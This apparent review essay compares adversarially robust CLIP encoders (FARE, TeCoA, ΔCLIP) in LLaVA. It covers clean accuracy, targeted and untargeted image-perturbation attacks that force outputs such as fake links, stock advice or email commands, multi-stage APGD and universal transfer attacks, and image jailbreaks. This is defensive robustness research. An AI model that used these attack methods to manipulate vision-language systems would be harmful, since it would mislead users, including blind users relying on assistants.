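ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs of ImageNet classes, chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong. FARE-4 lost 47 points on these images, although its training set included the same classes. ΔCLIP scored 22 points higher than FARE-4 on ImageNet-A and 28 points higher on Cars. In LLaVA, ΔCLIP scored 45.1% on TextVQA, compared with 27.1% for FARE-4 and 46.1% for the 336-pixel CLIP. On VizWiz, a set of questions from visually impaired people, FARE-4 scored 55.4% and ΔCLIP scored 52.2%.

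These gaps reflect more than the effect of broader adversarial training. OpenCLIP beats OpenAI's CLIP by 12 points on Cars without any robust training, so training on this kind of web data seems to help a model recognise cars. FARE-4's 14-point loss from its starting point accounts for only half of its gap to ΔCLIP. On ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP equals OpenCLIP but scores far below OpenAI's model, whose private training data Wang and colleagues consider unusually favourable for that test. Their comparison doesn't include an encoder of the same size as ΔCLIP trained on the same data without adversarial training, which would show how much accuracy ΔCLIP lost in becoming robust.

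ΔCLIP also has about twice as many parameters as FARE-4 (632 million against 304 million) and takes larger images. Ordinary CLIP scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-A at 336 pixels than at 224. In LLaVA, ordinary CLIP scored 37.0% on TextVQA in one of the group's tests and 46.1% in another that used the 336-pixel version. FARE-4 scored about the same in both tests (26.2% and 27.1%), so resolution probably explains most of CLIP's rise. ΔCLIP was also trained on 5.76 billion image views, over 2,000 times as many as FARE.

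The EuroSAT results fit the hypothesis poorly. ΔCLIP recovers all of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on EuroSAT's satellite images it stays about 24 points below the ordinary encoders. One possible reason is that fields, pastures and forests differ mainly in fine texture, and robust training may suppress that detail regardless of which images are used for training.

The 2024 paper has more direct evidence of overfitting, from the Tübingen group's trials with the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder. Raising FARE's learning rate tenfold increased clean ImageNet accuracy from 51.1% to 51.7% but lowered the average on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. TeCoA-2 shows the same pattern more strongly, with a gain of 5 points on ImageNet and a loss of 13 on the other datasets.

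But the strength of the attacks used in training also matters. On ViT-B/32, FARE training on ImageNet lowered accuracy on the other datasets by 3.6 points with attacks of strength 1/255 and by 15.5 points with attacks of strength 4/255. FARE-4 also lost 4.5 points on ImageNet itself, which overfitting to ImageNet cannot explain.

A comparison by Malik and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of ImageNet. They trained a LLaVA model around each of two publicly available ViT-H encoders. Both encoders had been adversarially pre-trained on web-scale image-text pairs, and one had then been adversarially trained on ImageNet as well. On unmodified images, the model without the ImageNet stage had an average caption score of 100.0 across COCO and Flickr30k, nearly the same as ordinary CLIP's 100.3. The model with the ImageNet stage averaged 82.9, and its TextVQA score was about half as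 high, at 21.0% compared with 42.3%.

This is good evidence that adversarial training on ImageNet can destroy abilities an encoder already has. But the extra stage trained the encoder as an ImageNet classifier, so it is more like TeCoA than FARE. FARE uses no labels and does less damage, and the comparison can't show how much of its smaller loss of accuracy has the same cause.

### Is compatibility with CLIP to blame?

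Malik and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on FARE's requirement to stay close to CLIP's embeddings. If the most robust way to represent images is very different from CLIP's, FARE cannot learn it. They argue that developers should drop this requirement and train the language model to work with whatever embeddings a robust encoder produces. Their claim is mainly about robustness under attack, but they also report better scores on unmodified images.

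*Robust-LLaVA*, the 2025 predecessor of this work, did not find such an advantage. The researchers built LLaVA models around two large encoders trained with both web-scale adversarial pre-training and the ImageNet stage. The better of the two averaged 66.6 on clean images across COCO, Flickr30k and TextVQA, compared with 72.9 for FARE-4 and 85.5 for CLIP. The researchers attributed FARE's lead over the large encoders to its closeness to CLIP.

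The 2026 paper added encoders without the ImageNet stage, and the order reversed. One is a ViT-L/14, the same size as FARE-4. The table shows average scores on unmodified images across two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four question-answering datasets (per cent).

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 54.6 |
| FARE-4, retrained at 336 pixels | 87.6 | 48.5 |
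| Adversarially pre-trained ViT-L/14 | 96.1 | 51.9 |

Encoder size cannot explain this result. What we can conclude from it about compatibility depends partly on whether the group also retrained LLaVA's language model for FARE-4, and their descriptions conflict. In the abstract, they call the older methods "plug-and-play" baselines, which suggests that they put FARE-4 into an already trained LLaVA. In the results section, however, they describe using LLaVA's standard two-stage training with all the encoders.

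The appendix doesn't settle the matter. According to its captions, the language model was fully fine-tuned, and FARE-4's score of 117.9 on clean COCO images, compared with 108.7 in the main results, looks like the effect of retraining. But Sim-CLIP, a similar encoder that also stays close to CLIP, has identical clean scores in the appendix and the main results, which would be very unlikely if the group had trained its language model in two different ways.

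The pre-trained encoder had the advantage of far more data than FARE-4. It also had the advantage of a language model adapted to it if FARE-4's language model was not retrained for the main results. The appendix scores give a rough idea of what retraining could achieve. FARE-4 is 8.6 points behind CLIP on COCO captions there, compared with 12.6 in the main results. On TextVQA the gap is 11 to 12 points in both. Retraining may therefore recover some of the loss in captions but does little for reading text.

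Comparing FARE with TeCoA is a better test of compatibility on clean images, because Schlarmann and colleagues trained both on the same data for the same time. Only FARE is trained to stay close to CLIP, and its accuracy is 7 points higher at both training strengths. Across the four encoders, average accuracy falls as distance from CLIP on clean images grows, in the order FARE-2, FARE-4, TeCoA-2, TeCoA-4. The drop is far from proportional to the distance. TeCoA-2's mean squared distance is five times FARE-4's (236.9 against 47.6), but its accuracy is only about one point lower.

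Staying close to CLIP protects clean accuracy when the encoder is trained on ImageNet, but it might limit that accuracy with much more training data. Researchers could test this by training an encoder with FARE's loss on web-scale images.

### What the alternatives require

Two groups left CLIP unchanged and trained LLaVA on attacked images instead. Wang and colleagues reported a "completely crashed model". In Malik and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA's scores on unmodified images fell from an average of 100.3 to 54.8 for captions and from 54.5% to 36.5% for accuracy on questions. It gained no robustness, scoring zero under their strongest attack.

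Malik and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, so the language model had to learn from features that an attacker could change almost at will. They think this disrupts the connection between image and text. Freezing the encoder cannot be the whole reason for the loss of accuracy, because Wang and colleagues let the encoder change slowly during this kind of training.

Both groups succeeded when they started from an adversarially pre-trained encoder, and the additional loss of accuracy on unmodified images was then modest. Malik and colleagues' caption average fell from 96.1 to 92.1. The COCO score of Wang and colleagues' LLaVA with ΔCLIP fell from 120.1 to 116.6 after training against attacks at 4/255, and to 108.6 after training at 8/255.

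Such encoders take a lot of computation to train. ΔCLIP took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, while FARE needs only two passes over ImageNet. Anyone who downloads a finished encoder can skip training the encoder itself, but must still train LLaVA's connecting layers and language model around it. Wang and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 32 graphics processors for the version of LLaVA that they trained at 8/255. FARE's lower accuracy may be acceptable to users who have a working vision-language model but lack the data or hardware to retrain it.

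## How well the models withstand stronger and different attacks

Weak attacks make models look more robust than they are, mainly when the models have been trained to resist attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenFlamingo with FARE-4, using 200 COCO images and a budget of 4/255. The captions scored 55.6 under the attack that Schlarmann and Hein had used in 2023, but only 21.7 under the group's newer attack, which took 40 minutes on average instead of five hours. With the original, undefended CLIP, the scores were 2.9 and 1.1, so testing on that model alone would have made the two attacks look about equally strong.

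### What defines an attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can follow its gradients. An attacker without the weights has to prepare the image on another model and hope that it also works on the target. Attackers also differ in how many steps they can run and in their goals. An untargeted attack only has to make the answer worse, while a targeted attack has to make the model produce a particular text.

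An attack's budget can only be interpreted with its norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. FARE and TeCoA train against the ℓ∞ norm, which limits each pixel value separately. The ℓ2 norm limits the combined size of all the changes, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot. A patch, such as a printed sticker, can cover a small area with any colours. On a 224×224-pixel image, a patch covering 1% of the area contains about 500 pixels, and each value can change by up to 255 levels, while FARE-4's training included only changes of up to 4 levels.

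Some defences add a hidden or random operation when the model runs, and an attack may fail only because it ignores that operation. Testers then need an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. FARE is an ordinary encoder with different weights and no such operation, so an attack that follows the gradients through all of LLaVA, including FARE, is already adaptive. The remaining doubts are whether the attack was strong enough and whether it was the right kind.

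### Making LLaVA write the attacker's text

Schlarmann and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2024 paper that stealth attacks on users through manipulated images are "no longer possible" once their encoder replaces CLIP. Their evidence is a test of targeted attacks on LLaVA, using six texts that an attacker might want it to output, including a website link, a false warning about vaccines, advice to sell stocks and a command to send an email. For each text, they attacked 25 images with 10,000 steps of APGD and counted an attack as successful if the output contained the exact text.

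All 150 attempts against the original CLIP succeeded, even at a budget of 2/255. At that budget, none succeeded against the four robust encoders. At 4/255, 3.3% of attempts succeeded against TeCoA-2, 2.0% against FARE-2, and none against TeCoA-4 or FARE-4. If we treat the attempts as independent, no successes in 150 means that the true success rate for such images and texts is probably below about 2%.

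The large number of steps makes this result more convincing. With only 500 steps at 2/255, the group's attack succeeded in just 59.3% of attempts with the original CLIP, so a short test would have made even an undefended model look partly safe. However, the attack might still succeed against a robust encoder if it ran for more than 10,000 steps.

Wang and colleagues, who built ΔCLIP, repeated the test with larger budgets. They used the same six texts, but with ten images for each and 5,000 steps, and people judged whether the attack had succeeded. They also scored the captions with CIDEr to see whether LLaVA still described the picture. The last row of the table gives results for a LLaVA model that they trained on attacked images as well.

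| LLaVA's encoder | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 | Captions at 4/255 | Captions at 8/255 | Captions at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| TeCoA-4 | 0% | 0% | 26.7% | 65.2 | 54.5 | 21.9 |
| FARE-4 | 0% | 1.7% | 65.0% | 80.4 | 57.9 | 8.0 |
| ΔCLIP | 0% | 1.7% | 55.0% | 121.1 | 103.5 | 18.3 |
| ΔCLIP, LLaVA trained at 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 107.8 | 94.5 | 37.0 |

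At 16/255, FARE-4 no longer protects LLaVA. The success rate varies with the text, from 20% for the email command to 90% for the link and the stock advice. But an attack this large may not be stealthy. Schlarmann and colleagues thought an attentive user could notice changes even at 4/255, and Wang and colleagues found that visible traces generally grew with the budget and were stronger in images made against robust encoders. However, a user who has never seen the original may mistake those traces for poor image quality.

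The evidence at 8/255 conflicts. One of Wang and colleagues' 60 attempts against FARE-4 succeeded, while Malik and colleagues describe targeted attacks at this budget as "largely successful". Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 steps, twice as many as Wang and colleagues, on 25 images with three target texts. They also used a version of FARE-4 they had retrained at 336 pixels, not the released 224-pixel encoder.

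The choice of texts is unlikely to explain the difference. Two of the three, the link and an insult to the user, were also in the test by Wang and colleagues, where the link succeeded in none of ten attempts and the insult in one. Even if the third, "Please Reset Your Password", had worked every time, the three would average only 37%. Scoring is also unlikely to explain it, because a human judge should accept any output that contains the exact text.

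That leaves the number of steps and the encoder as possible explanations. At the higher resolution, the attacker can alter 2.25 times as many pixels under the same limit per pixel. Malik and colleagues also describe encoders such as FARE-4 as only partially resistant at lower budgets. If that means some attacks succeeded at 4/255, the encoder is the more likely explanation, because the 2024 test used just as many steps at that budget and no attack succeeded. Running 10,000 steps against the released FARE-4 at 8/255 would show how much the number of steps matters.

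The claim in the abstract is therefore too broad. The released FARE-4 has resisted every reported attempt to force an exact output text with perturbations of up to 4/255, but its protection is uncertain at 8/255 and mostly fails at 16/255.

### Why a failed attack can still do harm

The attack success rate doesn't measure whether captions are any good, so the caption scores matter too. A model that described every picture as "a photo" would never write the attacker's text, and every attack on it would count as a failure. With FARE-4, no attack succeeded at 4/255, but the captions scored 80.4, compared with an average of 106.8 on clean COCO images in the same study. The two figures come from different sets of images, but they suggest that failed attacks still made the captions worse.

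In one published example, Wang and colleagues attacked a photograph of a parked motorcycle at 8/255, using a target text that began "Sell your stocks". LLaVA with FARE-4 answered, "A Sellwood sign is on the side of the road." This counted as a failed attack under the test's rules, but the caption contained part of the target text and did not mention the motorcycle.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the attack's lower success rate against TeCoA-4 at 16/255 has a similar cause, and that the model tends to produce text with little regard to the image. TeCoA-4's captions were the worst of the robust models' at 4/255, but the scores at 16/255 fit this explanation less well. A successful attack leaves a caption score near zero, so almost all of the average comes from the failed attempts. Captions from those attempts must have scored roughly 30 with TeCoA-4 and 22 with FARE-4. Both scores are poor,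 but TeCoA-4's is no worse, so it may just be harder to steer at large attack budgets.

Attackers can also use an image to jailbreak a model, making it comply with harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 both reduced the success of one such attack, but they warn that their preliminary test might overestimate robustness.

### Attacks that only need a wrong answer

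Making a caption inaccurate is much easier than making the model produce a specific text. In the 2024 tests, an untargeted attack at 4/255 lowered the COCO captioning score of LLaVA with FARE-4 from 102.4 to 40.9, while no targeted attack succeeded at that budget. An attacker who only wants a blind user's assistant to misdescribe a street, for example, doesn't need to control the exact wording.

The attack behind these figures has several stages. APGD first runs for 100 steps against each of a picture's five human-written captions in turn, using half-precision arithmetic, which is fast but less exact. Attacking all five helps because a model that has moved away from one correct description may still give another. After each run, the program sets aside the pictures that the model already captions very badly. Finally, it attacks the remaining pictures at higher precision, starting from the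 perturbation that has done the most harm.

Malik and colleagues measured how much the extra stages matter at 8/255. Their single attack runs APGD for 100 steps against one human caption or answer. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four question-answering datasets (per cent). The pre-trained encoder is the adversarially pre-trained ViT-L/14.

| LLaVA's encoder | Captions, single attack | Captions, multi-stage | Questions, single attack | Questions, multi-stage |
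|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 5.1 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE-4, retrained | 39.0 | 13.0 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Pre-trained encoder | 64.1 | 41.6 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| Pre-trained encoder, LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 65.3 | 43.5 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

FARE-4 loses two thirds of its caption score when the stronger multi-stage attack replaces the single one, while the pre-trained encoder loses about a third. The pre-trained encoder scores higher under the multi-stage attack than FARE-4 does under the single one. Its caption score is 1.6 times FARE-4's under the single attack and 3.2 times under the multi-stage attack, so weak testing does not explain its lead.

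Training LLaVA on attacked images helps most under the stronger attack, where it raises the question-answering score by 4.3 points. This worked best when Malik and colleagues left the robust encoder unchanged. When they trained the encoder too, the caption score under the multi-stage attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, so the extra training seems to have damaged the encoder's existing robustness.

Wang and colleagues ran the 2024 attack on the released FARE-4. At 8/255, its captions averaged 23.4 over the same two datasets, while the retrained version averaged 13.0 in Malik and colleagues' test. The higher resolution may again have helped the attacker, but scores also vary between papers when the encoder is the same. For the released FARE-4 on COCO at 4/255, they measured 52.8, while the 2024 paper reported 40.9. Wang and colleagues chose their own 500 random images and warn that the two sets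 of results are not directly comparable. Differences of a few points between papers should therefore carry little weight.

The gap between FARE-4 and ΔCLIP is far larger than that. At 8/255, LLaVA with ΔCLIP averaged 60.5 on captions, more than twice FARE-4's score. ΔCLIP also led in zero-shot classification at 4/255, with 60.0% on ImageNet against 35.4% for FARE-4 and 42.5% for TeCoA-4, and 88.0% on Cars against 12.7% for FARE-4. Some of this lead comes from ΔCLIP's better accuracy on clean images, but on Cars the attack lowered its accuracy by only 3.7 points, compared with 51.1 for FARE-4.

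However, ΔCLIP's last training stage used attacks at 8/255, so a test at that strength falls within the range it was trained on but outside FARE-4's. On EuroSAT's satellite images, ΔCLIP scored 5.0% under attack, which is less than both FARE-4's 11.1% and random guessing.

### Attackers who do not have the model

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares images on one model and uses them on another. They altered COCO images at 4/255 to attack OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP, then gave them to LLaVA. With the original CLIP, LLaVA's captions scored only 25.5, although the two systems have different language models and connections to the encoder. With FARE-4, the captions scored 108.8, about the same as on clean images. Images made against LLaVA with the original CLIP did not visibly lower the score with FARE-4 either, which was 105.3.

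This protects well against attackers who expect ordinary CLIP. But FARE's weights are public, so an attacker who suspects that a product uses them can download the encoder and use it to prepare adversarial images. The 2024 transfer test does not cover that case.

Malik and colleagues made adversarial COCO images against several encoders in LLaVA and tested each set on the other encoders, after fully fine-tuning the language model for each one. FARE-4's captions scored 117.9 without an attack. At an attack strength of 8/255, they scored 114.1 on images made against ordinary CLIP, 96.6 on images made against AdvXL-H, a large adversarially trained encoder, and 19.1 on images made against FARE-4 itself. An attacker without access to FARE-4 would therefore do better using another robust encoder than ordinary CLIP, but still far worse than by attacking FARE-4 directly.

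Malik and colleagues conclude that whether an attack transfers between models depends mainly on the vision encoder and much less on the language model. If so, hiding the language model gives little protection when the attacker knows the encoder. The OpenFlamingo result with ordinary CLIP supports this, but testing it directly would require making adversarial images against OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 and trying them on LLaVA with FARE-4.

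Attackers can also prepare one perturbation for all images instead of a new one for each. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for making such a universal perturbation, which fools many CLIP models and the vision-language models built on them. The method starts with a random pattern and adds it to a batch of ImageNet images. In each step, it selects a few encoders from a pool of up to 64, favouring those the pattern fools least and those rarely selected before. It then adjusts the pattern to make these encoders' embeddings of the altered images less similar to their embeddings of the clean ones. In the standard version, the pattern may change no pixel value by more than 12/255.

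The method needs only image encoders, not the language model or the user's question. Its untargeted version resembles the attack used in FARE's training. A universal pattern is easier to resist than a perturbation fitted to each image if the budget and aim are the same. But a budget of 12/255 is three times the 4/255 used to train FARE-4, so that training does not guarantee that the encoder will resist the pattern.

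Huang and colleagues also describe versions of their attack that use an ℓ2 limit or a patch. These matter for FARE and TeCoA because both methods train only against small changes to every pixel. Their scores under ℓ∞ attacks, even strong ones, are not evidence that the models can withstand a patch.

### Defences added when the model runs

Malik and colleagues also tried to protect LLaVA when it uses ordinary CLIP by adding random noise to each image before the encoder processes it. In their main setting, the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know the particular noise. They also tested an attacker who expects noise and averages the loss over several noisy copies of the image in each step. Even against this attacker, noise raised LLaVA's scores from near zero to about the level of robust models. The noise did little harm on clean images.

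Their explanation is that a carefully chosen perturbation puts attacked images in a fragile position in CLIP's feature space, which random changes disturb. As the noise increased, the average cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. In their most robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so adding noise hardly changed it.

Malik and colleagues state that the gains from noise do not extend to an attacker with full knowledge who adapts completely to the defence, and they recommend it only where the attacker lacks that knowledge. FARE's lower but still useful scores, by contrast, come from tests in which the attacker had access to the encoder, the language model and all their gradients. Equal scores for CLIP with noise and for FARE would therefore not indicate equal security.

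Changing the prompt helped even less. When LLaVA used ordinary CLIP, warning it that the image might be manipulated or putting random text before the question improved its results only slightly under the multi-stage attack.

Adding a second encoder did not solve the problem either. Malik and colleagues combined AdvXL-G, another large adversarially trained encoder, with ordinary CLIP in one LLaVA model. The model's score on clean COCO captioning rose to 125.9, from 110.4 with AdvXL-G alone, but under a single attack at 8/255 it scored only 10.9, compared with 75.6 for AdvXL-G alone. Under the same attack, combining AdvXL-G with FARE-4 gave 49.3, barely above the 46.7 for FARE-4 alone. The attacker needs to fool only the weaker encoder, so a developer who adds ordinary CLIP to recover lost detail also loses most of the protection.
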